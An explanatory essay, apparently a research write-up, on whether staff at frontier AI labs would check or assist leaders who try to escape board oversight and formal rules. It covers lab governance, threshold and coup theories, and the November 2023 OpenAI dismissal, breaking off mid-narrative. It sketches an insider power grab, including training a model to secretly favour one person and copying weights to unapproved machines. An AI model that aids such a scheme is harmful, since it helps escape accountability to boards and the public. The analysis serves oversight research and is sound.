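# Whether frontier AI lab staff side with their leaders against boards and formal rules

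## Who can overrule the head of an AI lab, and where the staff come in

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A chief executive and a small circle of senior executives (the leadership) run each lab day to day. A board of directors has legal authority to appoint, supervise and remove the chief executive. The leadership is also bound by formal rules, which include charters, bylaws, ordinary law, and safety frameworks that commit a lab to certain tests before it releases a model. These arrangements matter more as models grow more capable, because someone who controlled such a model without supervision could use it to gain power that no board, law or public had granted. An attempt by people inside a lab to do this is called an insider power grab.

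If a chief executive orders a training run to continue after the board has ordered it to stop, or wants to release a model when the lab's safety framework forbids it, several thousand employees have to decide whether to obey the chief executive. They include the people who hold the passwords, run the payroll and advise the others on what they may legally do. OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, resigned. Whether staff would restrain or help a leader who tried to escape oversight depends in part on what the oversight consists of, which differs considerably from lab to lab.

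### Who can remove the chief executive

In 2023, a majority of the directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board could legally dismiss the chief executive. The board controlled the company that built and sold the models, and no shareholder could vote the directors out.

OpenAI added a layer of governance in October 2025, in a restructuring it negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. The Foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Formally, the nonprofit still has the last word, but the two boards have almost the same members. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the company, counts only two members of the Foundation's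 11-person board who do not also sit on the corporation's: Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The Foundation could therefore hardly overrule the corporation's board unless directors who sit on both changed their minds. The scorecard also concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, which is a campaigner's judgment and harder to check than the head count.

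The Foundation also has a narrower power that doesn't require dismissing anyone. Its safety and security committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined, has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. It is harder to tell how firmly the Foundation would use any of its powers. Its own wealth lies in the company it oversees, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value at the end of 2025. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that OpenAI added the heads of two banks to its boards in July 2026 with a possible 2027 stock market listing in view. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys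 general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure depressed the price of a listing.

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides the power between two bodies. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's filing for investors, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust uses a special share (Class T) to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other body is a company owned by seven co-founders. It holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust fills four board seats and the general vote, which the founders control, fills three. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If most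 of them cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, and the share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The trustees could therefore remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, only through the directors they elect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. However, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block some major decisions. If the three founder-elected directors stood by Amodei, all four trust-elected directors would have to vote together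 to remove him.

That margin has already disappeared once, though no decision depended on it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) records that a trust-elected director resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in October. The board then had three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal. Leaders also have a smaller opening to influence the choice of trustees. Trustees choose new trustees, but Zinner reports that they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

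Unusually, Anthropic gives employees who are not co-founders a formal say through Class E shares, which have no economic value but carry a vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, Anthropic's charter gives employees something close to the role that OpenAI's staff improvised in 2023, when they decided a dispute between the leadership and its overseer. The need for employees' votes would restrain the founders only if they could not count on getting them. Fortune reported that before the listing, the comparable power lay with investors, a supermajority of whom could undo the arrangement.

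Google DeepMind is a simpler case because it is a subsidiary. Its chief executive answers to Google's management, which answers to the parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. No independent body stands between the lab and its owner. Staff who sided with DeepMind's head against Google would be defying the company that owns the models and computers and pays their salaries. If Alphabet's own leaders attempted a power grab, staff would be in a different position, because the orders would come through the ordinary chain of command.

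Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds about 60% of the shareholder votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he has the votes to replace them. Apart from courts and regulators, employees are best placed to stop a chief executive with this much control. Founder control is not rare. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which is the usual way for founders to keep control.

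### How employees take sides

Even when a board clearly has the authority to dismiss a chief executive, the dismissal takes effect only when someone revokes that person's access and managers start taking instructions from the successor. Employees who dislike the decision, or the leadership's efforts to evade it, can act in several ways.

The most visible way for staff to respond is a joint threat to leave, in which many employees say they will resign unless the other side gives way. This puts pressure on the other side because much of a lab's value lies in its people, and competitors would hire them quickly. Staff who mean to keep their jobs can protest together in milder ways, through open letters, petitions and walkouts. An employee can also become a whistleblower by taking evidence of wrongdoing to a body able to act on it, such as the board or a regulator. A smaller act is to refuse a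 task, such as switching off a log or copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an unapproved machine. Employees can also quietly comply, doing the work as asked whatever they think of it.

These acts need very different numbers of people. One employee with documents can make a report. A joint threat takes hundreds of people, who first have to find out about one another. Refusal stops a project only if everyone able to do the job refuses, and a manager who meets one refusal can usually ask somebody else. The same workforce may therefore be good at exposing a leader but poor at stopping one.

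Quiet compliance deserves the most attention in thinking about an insider power grab, because the scheme depends far more on staff doing the work than on their open support. A chief executive who wanted a model that secretly favours one person's instructions would need someone to alter the training data, someone else to approve the computing time, and a third person to keep the change out of the board's papers. None of them would need to sign a letter or feel any enthusiasm, and some might not know what their work was for. The scheme would need their labour unless AI systems could do these jobs instead.

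Outsiders know least about whether staff quietly comply with their leaders' requests or refuse them. Letters, resignations, lawsuits and leaks reach the public, but the records of compliance are in internal logs and message archives, which the leadership controls. A successful refusal can also go unseen if a manager drops the request and nobody mentions it again. Silence from a lab is therefore poor evidence of whether staff support its leaders, since they may be content, frightened or uninformed, or may have settled the matter in private.

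### Loyal to whom, or to what

Employees who side with a chief executive are usually called loyal, but loyalty can mean at least three things. An employee loyal to the leader would follow that person, to a new employer if necessary. An employee loyal to the company wants it to survive with its teams, projects and share value intact, and would accept a different chief executive who achieved that. An employee loyal to the mission cares about a purpose, such as developing AI safely for everyone's benefit, and could in principle welcome the leader's removal or a smaller company.

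In ordinary times, loyalty to the leader, the company and the mission all lead staff to get on with their work, but under strain these loyalties conflict. If the leader leaves to start a rival, people loyal to the leader follow, while those loyal to the company stay. If a board proposes to close the lab because its research has become too dangerous, only the mission gives staff a reason to agree. If a leader breaks the charter while the business thrives, loyalty to the mission is a reason to oppose the leader, and personal loyalty is a reason to support them. Company loyalty could lead staff either way, depending on whether they fear the scandal more than the loss of the leader. A signature on a letter demanding a dismissed chief executive's return does not show which of these loyalties motivated the signer.

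Devotion to a mission doesn't always lead staff to side with the rules either. An employee may believe that the world is safer if this lab stays ahead of its competitors, and that this leader is the one who can keep it there. That employee would see a board that gets in the way as a threat to the mission. Anthropic's registration statement comes close to joining loyalty to the mission with loyalty to the leaders when it describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", words that both Wise and KSL picked out. Staff who accept that description have a mission-based reason to side with the founders against the trust, even though the company created the trust to protect the same mission.

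### A check, or a ready supply of collaborators

On the more hopeful of two readings, staff are a check on leaders, able and willing to stop or expose those who break formal rules. A lab cannot run without its specialists, who are expensive to replace. They see what happens inside the lab, which directors mostly do not. Many could find another job quickly, and many joined because they took the dangers of AI seriously. A leader who knows this has a reason not to break the rules. If this reading is right, staff resistance should depend on how serious the breach is, not on how popular the leader is. Staff should act against their own leaders when they learn of a grave violation, even when it costs them money. They should also back a board that shows them good evidence of misconduct, and defend colleagues whom the company punishes for speaking up.

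The darker reading is that these same staff are ready collaborators, most of them without any bad intent. Leaders choose whom to hire and promote, and much of the staff's wealth may be in shares whose value depends on the company's continued rise. Employees know the chief executive from years of meetings but may never have spoken to a director. They see their own part of the work and take the rest on trust. People who object tend to leave, so the remaining workforce becomes a little more agreeable with each departure. On this reading, we would expect staff to mobilise fast when a board endangers the company, but slowly, if at all, when the leadership breaks a rule. Dissent would come from individuals, who would usually end up leaving. Staff would carry out doubtful requests, particularly when they arrive in small pieces.

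If a board dismisses a popular chief executive and gives its staff little explanation, both readings allow for a revolt. Conscientious employees might see an unjustified act that endangers the mission, and collaborators would see a threat to their leader and their shares. The November 2023 revolt is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests, at least until one knows what the staff had learned and what they wanted. A case that distinguished the readings would need a leadership that had clearly broken a rule, and employees who knew it and had something to lose by objecting. Each reading may also be true of some employees. If one in twenty would refuse and the rest would comply, there would be plenty of people to expose a scheme but far too few to stop it by refusing.

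No clear-cut insider power grab at a frontier lab is on the public record, so all the evidence is indirect. Economic and political theory can specify when subordinates abandon a leader, but not whether those conditions hold at a given lab. Sworn testimony about OpenAI gives the closest look at a real choice between a leader and a board, though the witnesses have interests of their own. Leadership fights at other companies help to show whether OpenAI's staff acted unusually. Petitions record what employees demanded and how many signed, but give little information about those who did not. The treatment of individual dissenters shows the consequences of objecting, which their colleagues can see too. Research on employee shares can measure how ownership affects people's willingness to report wrongdoing, though mostly at ordinary firms. Experiments and surveys on loyalty can separate motives that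 are mixed together in real events, but the participants seldom have a career or a fortune at stake. Researchers can only forecast how far any of this evidence will still apply once AI systems do much of the labs' work.

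## What economic and political theory predicts

Economists and political scientists have studied people in positions much like that of a lab's staff, such as workers at a company facing a hostile takeover and army officers during a coup. Their models identify factors that could lead an employee to back or abandon the leadership, including what the employee stands to lose, how many colleagues have already chosen a side, and which side looks likely to win.

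### Why workers might defend their manager

In *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, Pagano and Volpin (2005) explain why employees and managers are natural allies against a takeover. In their model, a founder sells most of a firm to scattered shareholders and appoints a manager who owns only a small part of it. An outside investor can then try to buy enough shares to take control. The manager cares about the value of that stake and about a "quiet life", which means not policing the workers closely and perhaps being popular with them.

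Workers make an effort only if they would lose more by shirking than the effort costs them. Suppose the manager checks a fraction q of them, and a worker caught shirking falls from wage w to the outside wage w₀. If effort costs c, people work when q(w − w₀) is at least c, so the lowest wage that keeps them working is w₀ + c/q. Lax supervision therefore requires higher pay. If c is 10, the firm must pay 40 above the outside wage when the manager checks a quarter of the workers, and 20 when the manager checks half. Checking half instead of a quarter would save the firm 20 per worker. A manager with 2% of the shares would gain only 0.4 per worker, and will not tighten supervision if avoiding the trouble is worth more. A raider who has bought half the company would gain 10 per worker, and so has a much stronger reason to tighten supervision and cut pay.

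The other shareholders pay for most of the manager's generosity to workers. Workers can rely on that generosity because the manager would choose the same policy even without a raider. They resist the raider because they expect worse treatment from him. If they own enough shares to block the takeover, they will sell only at a price that makes up for their lost wages, and Pagano and Volpin show that this price always leaves the raider no profit. Workers without shares can still lobby and demonstrate, which makes the takeover more expensive. In 1997, unions, politicians and the media joined a protest against the German steelmaker Krupp-Hoesch's hostile bid for its rival Thyssen. Krupp withdrew the bid and eventually negotiated a friendly deal.

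Some of these assumptions fit an AI lab. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so generous staff pay cost him little. The staff were well paid and had a stake in the company's value. OpenAI's nonprofit board fits the role of challenger much less well. It was not buying shares in 2023, so employees couldn't defeat it by refusing to sell, and it had no profit to make from a pay cut. Only the lobbying part of the model applies, and the reason for lobbying is different. For staff to lobby, they had to fear that their shares would lose value if the company lost its leader or its investors, and they could fear this even if they thought the directors meant well. Anthropic is a little closer to the model, because its Class E shares give employees votes that the founders might be able to use against the trust.

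Even with so many changes, the model amounts to more than the truism that people defend their income. The alliance needs only two conditions, which are that staff expect to be worse off under the challenger and that treating them well costs the incumbent little. The model also has a testable implication that staff support should last only as long as the good treatment. *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions*, a study of firms whose employees hold substantial voting rights, found evidence of this. The employees' votes protected managers and allowed them to make acquisitions that destroyed value, but the support depended on favourable treatment.

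Pagano and Volpin mention an exception for firms whose survival is in doubt, where workers may prefer a raider who offers lower pay but safer jobs. A lab's board could likewise gain staff support by showing that the chief executive's conduct threatened the company. If dismissing the chief executive looks like the greater threat, staff will lean towards the chief executive for the same reason. They will care whether the chief executive broke a rule only if the breach harms them. If the model is right, a leader could violate the charter and keep the workforce's support, provided the business did well.

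### How a few willing people can produce a unanimous letter

In Pagano and Volpin's share-plan model, the workers act as one, but real employees decide separately and take account of what others do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a participation threshold, the number of others who must already have joined an action before that person joins. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, which often fall as more people join because the authorities are less likely to punish any one participant. Granovetter mentions strikes as an application and expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it.

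His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but the riot ends there because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters and there is only one. This change raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

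In general, if F(x) is the share of the group whose thresholds are no higher than x, and r(t) is the share that has joined by step t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Abrupt jumps also occur without the artificial spacing of the thresholds in the example. Granovetter tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25 in a group of 100. As the standard deviation rose towards about 12.2, the number of rioters rose slowly to six, and just beyond that point it jumped to nearly 100. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit the article with shifting attention from people's average interest in an action to how that interest is distributed.

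The example shows why a near-unanimous staff letter is hard to interpret. If 100 employees had the thresholds of the original crowd, all of them would sign, although only one would have signed alone and half would have waited until at least 50 colleagues had signed. The letter would look the same if all 100 had been willing to sign alone. The number of names on OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023 therefore reveals little about what the average signer privately thought. A petition with a single name is just as ambiguous, since one more signature might have set off a mass protest.

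People also pay more attention to friends than to strangers. In one of Granovetter's calculations, 48 people out of 100 have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50% is still holding back. This person has 20 friends in the group, 15 of whom have joined. If each friend counts double, the share of joiners looks like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Close-knit research teams could draw in their own members this way. Chance also affects the outcome. If groups of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about 37% of the groups will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will stop at one person. Two labs with similar staff could therefore respond very differently to the same event, so the outcome of one revolt is weak evidence of how the next will go.

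A person's threshold for joining in is also distinct from their opinion of the action. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom neither approved of stealing nor particularly wanted to do it, but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) bases a theory of revolution on this gap between what people want and what they show. A private preference is the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference is the one they display. Preference falsification means displaying a preference one does not hold.

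In Kuran's model, a person who privately prefers x and publicly supports y receives R(y) + N(y | x). R is the reputation term, which covers the rewards and punishments for being known to support y. Supporting either side becomes better for a person's reputation as that side grows. N is the integrity term, which is highest when y matches x because people suffer when they misrepresent themselves. People ignore their own tiny effect on the outcome. Someone who privately wants change will therefore keep publicly supporting the government until the opposition is large enough that the relief of being honest outweighs any remaining loss of reputation.

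Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah of Iran's rule ended, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive. A regime can have nearly everyone's public support and lose it after a minor shock, but growing discontent alone isn't enough to cause this, since the discontented still gain by keeping quiet. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) reports computer simulations that test whether Kuran's model can explain why such collapses are possible but rare.

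At a lab, preference falsification could hide support for either side. An employee who thought the directors were right might sign a letter against them to avoid being the team's only holdout. Another who distrusted the chief executive might applaud at company meetings for years. Both the leadership's popularity and a revolt on its behalf could therefore be more fragile than they look. A mission or rule affects the integrity term in Kuran's model, because some employees would find it painful to support a leader who had broken the charter. Kuran expects people with the strongest private convictions to hold out longest, as the shah's firmest supporters did at great risk to themselves. Whether such people at a lab could set off a wider protest would depend on their colleagues' thresholds for joining in.

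One objection to these theories is that hidden preferences and unseen thresholds can explain any event once it has happened. People may also have acted alike without influencing one another, as in an example Granovetter takes from the sociologist Max Weber, in which everyone on a street opens an umbrella because it has started to rain. Nearly every OpenAI employee may have concluded independently that the dismissal was wrong. Evidence could help distinguish these explanations. In a cascade, signing should speed up as the tally becomes visible, whereas independent decisions should not depend on how many people have already signed. If people falsified their preferences, what they say in confidence should differ from what they signed.

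Granovetter suggests using the order in which people join as a rough measure of their thresholds. He reports a test by David Dozier, who fitted equations to data on the spread of family planning in 18 Korean villages and used them to predict the outcome in five others. The threshold method did much better than standard methods when the equations explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Granovetter urges caution about the good results because some of the variables could not have been measured before the period under study. Researchers could analyze a staff letter in a similar way if they knew when each person signed, though the order would partly reflect who was awake at the time.

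### What a conditional pledge changes

Signing a letter that says "we may leave unless ..." risks much less than resigning, because the signer leaves only if the board refuses and the signer then follows through. Suppose leaving would cost an employee 100, mostly in unvested shares. If the employee sees a 20% chance that the board will refuse, and a 50% chance of then leaving, the expected cost of signing is 10. Each further signature makes a refusal less likely, which lowers the expected cost for the next person. The word "may" also allows someone to sign and then stay without breaking a promise.

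Conditional wording therefore lowers participation thresholds. If the crowd in which the riot stopped at one person were instead deciding whether to sign a letter, softer wording might reduce every threshold above zero by one. The crowd would then have one person with threshold 0, two with threshold 1, and one at each level from 2 to 98. The first signer would bring in the two people with threshold 1, those three signatures would bring in the people with thresholds 2 and 3, and the letter would go on to collect all 100 names without anyone changing their mind about the dispute. A conditional pledge makes a unanimous letter easier to get, but the signatures are poor evidence of how many people would leave.

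The board that receives the letter can't tell how many staff would leave either. If losing a third of them would cripple the lab, the directors may give in without learning whether a third would have gone. Waiting to find out would hurt the lab if customers and investors also believe the threat.

Staff could use the same device against their own leaders by pledging to stop work on a model unless the company carried out the tests its safety framework required. But the people who set their pay and assign their projects would know who had signed, and would still be in charge if the pledge failed. Signing a pledge to support a dismissed chief executive is safer when that person seems likely to return, so the risk of signing depends on who staff think will win.

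### Backing the side that looks likely to win

Naunihal Singh's theory of military coups centres on expectations about who will win. His book *Seizing power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Other scholars had treated coups as battles, which the stronger force wins, or as elections, which the more popular side wins. Singh treats them as coordination games, in which everyone has a reason to do what the others are doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Orbach's (2017) review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, notes that most of the officers Singh interviewed gave their own politics little weight. They chose the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

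A simple calculation shows how this could work in a lab. Suppose an employee who prefers the board gets 3 from backing it if it wins, 1 from backing the chief executive if the chief executive wins, and nothing from backing the loser. If the employee puts the board's chance of winning at p, backing the board is worth 3p on average and backing the chief executive is worth 1 − p, so the employee backs the board only if p is above one quarter. A colleague with the opposite preferences backs the board only if p is above three quarters. If everyone puts the board's chance at one in five, they all back the chief executive, even if most of them prefer the board, and the board loses as they expected. The number of people who prefer each side matters only when p is between one quarter and three quarters. Ngo's essay *Power Lies Trembling*, which links Singh's theory to Kuran's, uses the same reasoning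 to explain how very unpopular dictators stay in power.

Coup leaders often seize the main broadcaster for this reason. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that a coup has to appear inevitable, and that its leaders should announce that they have already succeeded. Their audience needs common knowledge, meaning that people have heard the claim and know that others have too, and a broadcast creates this better than private messages do. It also helps if a named leader appears in person, since people assume nobody would take that risk without expecting to win. Singh thinks the plotters in Turkey in 2016 made a mistake by having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, and that King Juan Carlos defeated a coup in Spain in 1981 by opposing it on television in full military uniform.

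A board that dismisses a chief executive is using a legal power, and neither side need resemble coup plotters, but employees can still face the same coordination problem as soldiers in a coup. The chief executive starts with something like a coup leader's control of the radio station, because senior managers already pass on the chief executive's messages. Directors may have no regular way to address staff, and lawyers may advise them to say little. A board would do better to name a successor at once and have well-known managers appear alongside them. According to Orbach, Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, partly because generals have more influence over what others hear. If labs are similar, a few executives could shape expectations more than hundreds of junior signatories.

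The board's supporters have to coordinate too. Tyson and Smith (2016), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model a regime that opponents can attack and adherents can defend, with each group's decisions affecting the other's. If employees who agree with the board stay silent because they expect to lose, the board looks weaker and more of their colleagues join the revolt.

Singh makes the stronger claim, in an article for Good Authority, that public opinion has no effect on whether coups succeed. He had no continuous polling for most countries, so he used substitutes for popularity such as economic growth and democratic government, neither of which made coups less likely to succeed. The evidence is indirect, and it concerns civilians, who are outside the chain of command, while a lab's employees are more like soldiers.

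Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that ideology mattered more in the coups he has studied. In July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler kept telling others that the whole army supported them, but nobody believed them once it was clear that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in 1936, rebel officers seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to put them down, and even the rebels regarded his authority as divine. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist, similarly notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that plotters in Ghana in 1967 gained control of the messaging, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway.

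A defender of Singh could reply that loyalty and ideology also shape expectations. A German officer who knew how many soldiers revered Hitler had good reason to expect them to stay loyal. If so, however, sincere beliefs limit what a clever announcement can achieve. The reply also explains the Ghanaian officers less well, since they may simply have been loyal. The Japanese case is the most encouraging for formal rules. If every employee expected colleagues to treat a board's lawful decision as final, obeying it would be the safe choice even for the chief executive's admirers. A charter that few employees have read is unlikely to create that expectation.

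### Timing, information and job offers

The theories broadly agree about when staff will mobilise. If Pagano and Volpin are right, managers build the alliance through pay and share plans before any dispute, and staff mobilise when someone threatens those terms. Granovetter and Kuran give reasons to expect a long quiet period and then a rush, with many people joining only after many others have. In Singh's theory, early impressions of who is winning can decide the outcome before most people have examined the merits. A sudden dismissal gives all staff a reason to choose a side at the same time, knowing that their colleagues are choosing too. A chief executive who evades safety rules in small steps over a year creates no such moment. Staff should therefore resist a board's abrupt action more readily than a leader's gradual one, even if they disapprove equally of both.

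The theories differ about which information would change people's behaviour. For Pagano and Volpin's workers, proof of misconduct matters only if it affects their own prospects or the company's survival. In a threshold model, what colleagues have done can matter as much as the misconduct itself. Granovetter describes cases where many people have already acted but kept it private, so others who would have followed them never do. If a lab published an anonymous count of internal objections, it might prompt those others to object too. Singh's theory implies that a board should present its evidence to all staff at once, because an employee told in private still doesn't know what the others know.

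Outside job offers could push staff in either direction. A worker who could earn just as much elsewhere has no pay premium to protect, so in Pagano and Volpin's model good offers should weaken the alliance with managers, except among people who would forfeit valuable shares by leaving. In a threshold model, good offers reduce what staff risk by protesting, whoever the target is. Staff at frontier labs, whom competitors are eager to hire, should therefore be unusually free to oppose their own leaders. But an offer from a company that is also hiring the dismissed chief executive protects staff who side with the chief executive and does little for anyone who wants to defend the board. It also shows publicly that the chief executive's supporters have somewhere to go, which in Singh's theory could sway even employees who would never take the job.

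## OpenAI in November 2023: what staff did and what they later said under oath

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, and agreed late the following Tuesday to take him back. In between, almost every employee signed a letter demanding his return and threatening mass resignations. For the next two years, outsiders had to guess at the signers' motives from social media posts, leaks and anonymous interviews. Sworn evidence became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard testimony from several people involved in the dismissal. They said the dispute began with complaints from Altman's senior staff, two of whom later signed the letter.

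### How senior staff made the case for dismissal

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition (sworn questioning before trial), he said this had not been feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left for various reasons. The six who remained were Altman, Sutskever, company president Greg Brockman, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; AI policy researcher Helen Toner; and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

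The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had already complained to Altman directly. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which she told him that constant panic and changing priorities were causing chaos. In his memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had subtly retaliated against her for her feedback. Other employees had also complained to the board about Altman's behaviour, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

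Murati and Sutskever had evidence about Altman, and it reached the board. Toner testified that the two executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own. This is the episode's best evidence that insiders can be a check on a lab's leadership. It took just a handful of people, and it worked only because the board's membership had changed.

Sutskever also made his case against Altman in secret, which weakened it. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He did not check the claims with most of the people named in them. For example, he included Murati's account of what Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had said about Altman's departure from an earlier job, without asking Lightcap. When a lawyer asked why, Sutskever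 said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

One of these second-hand claims concerned a formal rule. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models. According to the Business Insider story *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly told colleagues that the legal department saw no need for the safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's memo included this dispute, but he conceded in his deposition that he did not know first-hand whether the model went through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. Murati, who supplied the screenshots on the subject, testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Bret Taylor, who became the chair of OpenAI's board after Altman's return, has said that a law firm's review found that Altman's dismissal was not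 based on concerns about product safety or security.

The directors' case was therefore broader than a single broken rule, and harder to explain. Toner told the court that there was no single cause, but rather "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever may also have had a personal grievance. According to a New York Times story carried by the Star-Advertiser, Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level in October 2023, and Sutskever took it as a slight. This would have given Altman's supporters an easy reply to Sutskever's allegations, though it does not make them false.

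### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

At about noon in San Francisco on Friday, the board announced that it had removed Altman and that Murati would be interim chief executive. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman had voted for it. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Staff learned of the decision at about the same time as the public. Brockman, whom the board had also removed as chair, resigned about four hours later. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had been important to OpenAI's newest models, quit too.

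Brockman later recalled people "streaming out of the office" and gathering at homes around the Bay Area, where they gave speeches in packed backyards about what to do next (*OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*). He and Altman may have been trying to influence those conversations. McCauley said in her deposition that she and other directors heard reports that the two men were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her testimony is good evidence that the directors heard these reports, but much weaker evidence of the calls themselves, because she was not on them.

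On Saturday, Lightcap told staff in a memo that Altman's dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, Fortune (2023) reported that day. Employees now had a senior executive's word that Altman had not broken a serious rule. Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company to investors and discussing which former colleagues to include. At about nine in the evening, Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and employees reposted the message, many adding a heart. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, wrote that most employees, including Murati, publicly supported Altman and Brockman that night.

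Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea. The other directors were a lot more supportive, he said, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with support from investors, including Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor. By then, Murati, the board's interim chief executive, was working to undo its decision to fire him. In text messages that became trial exhibits, Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said he did. The board issued a second statement saying that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name to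 it.

At about nine that night, Sutskever told staff that Altman would not be coming back and that Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, would replace Murati. At about eleven, Nadella posted that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. These times come from a newsletter's timeline in *OpenAI: A Look At Its Unique Culture that Helped It Survive A Crisis*. Nadella said that colleagues would join the two men but did not say how many. Microsoft's offer to employ everyone at OpenAI appeared in the staff letter a few hours later. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then confirmed the offer in a post on X, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff*.

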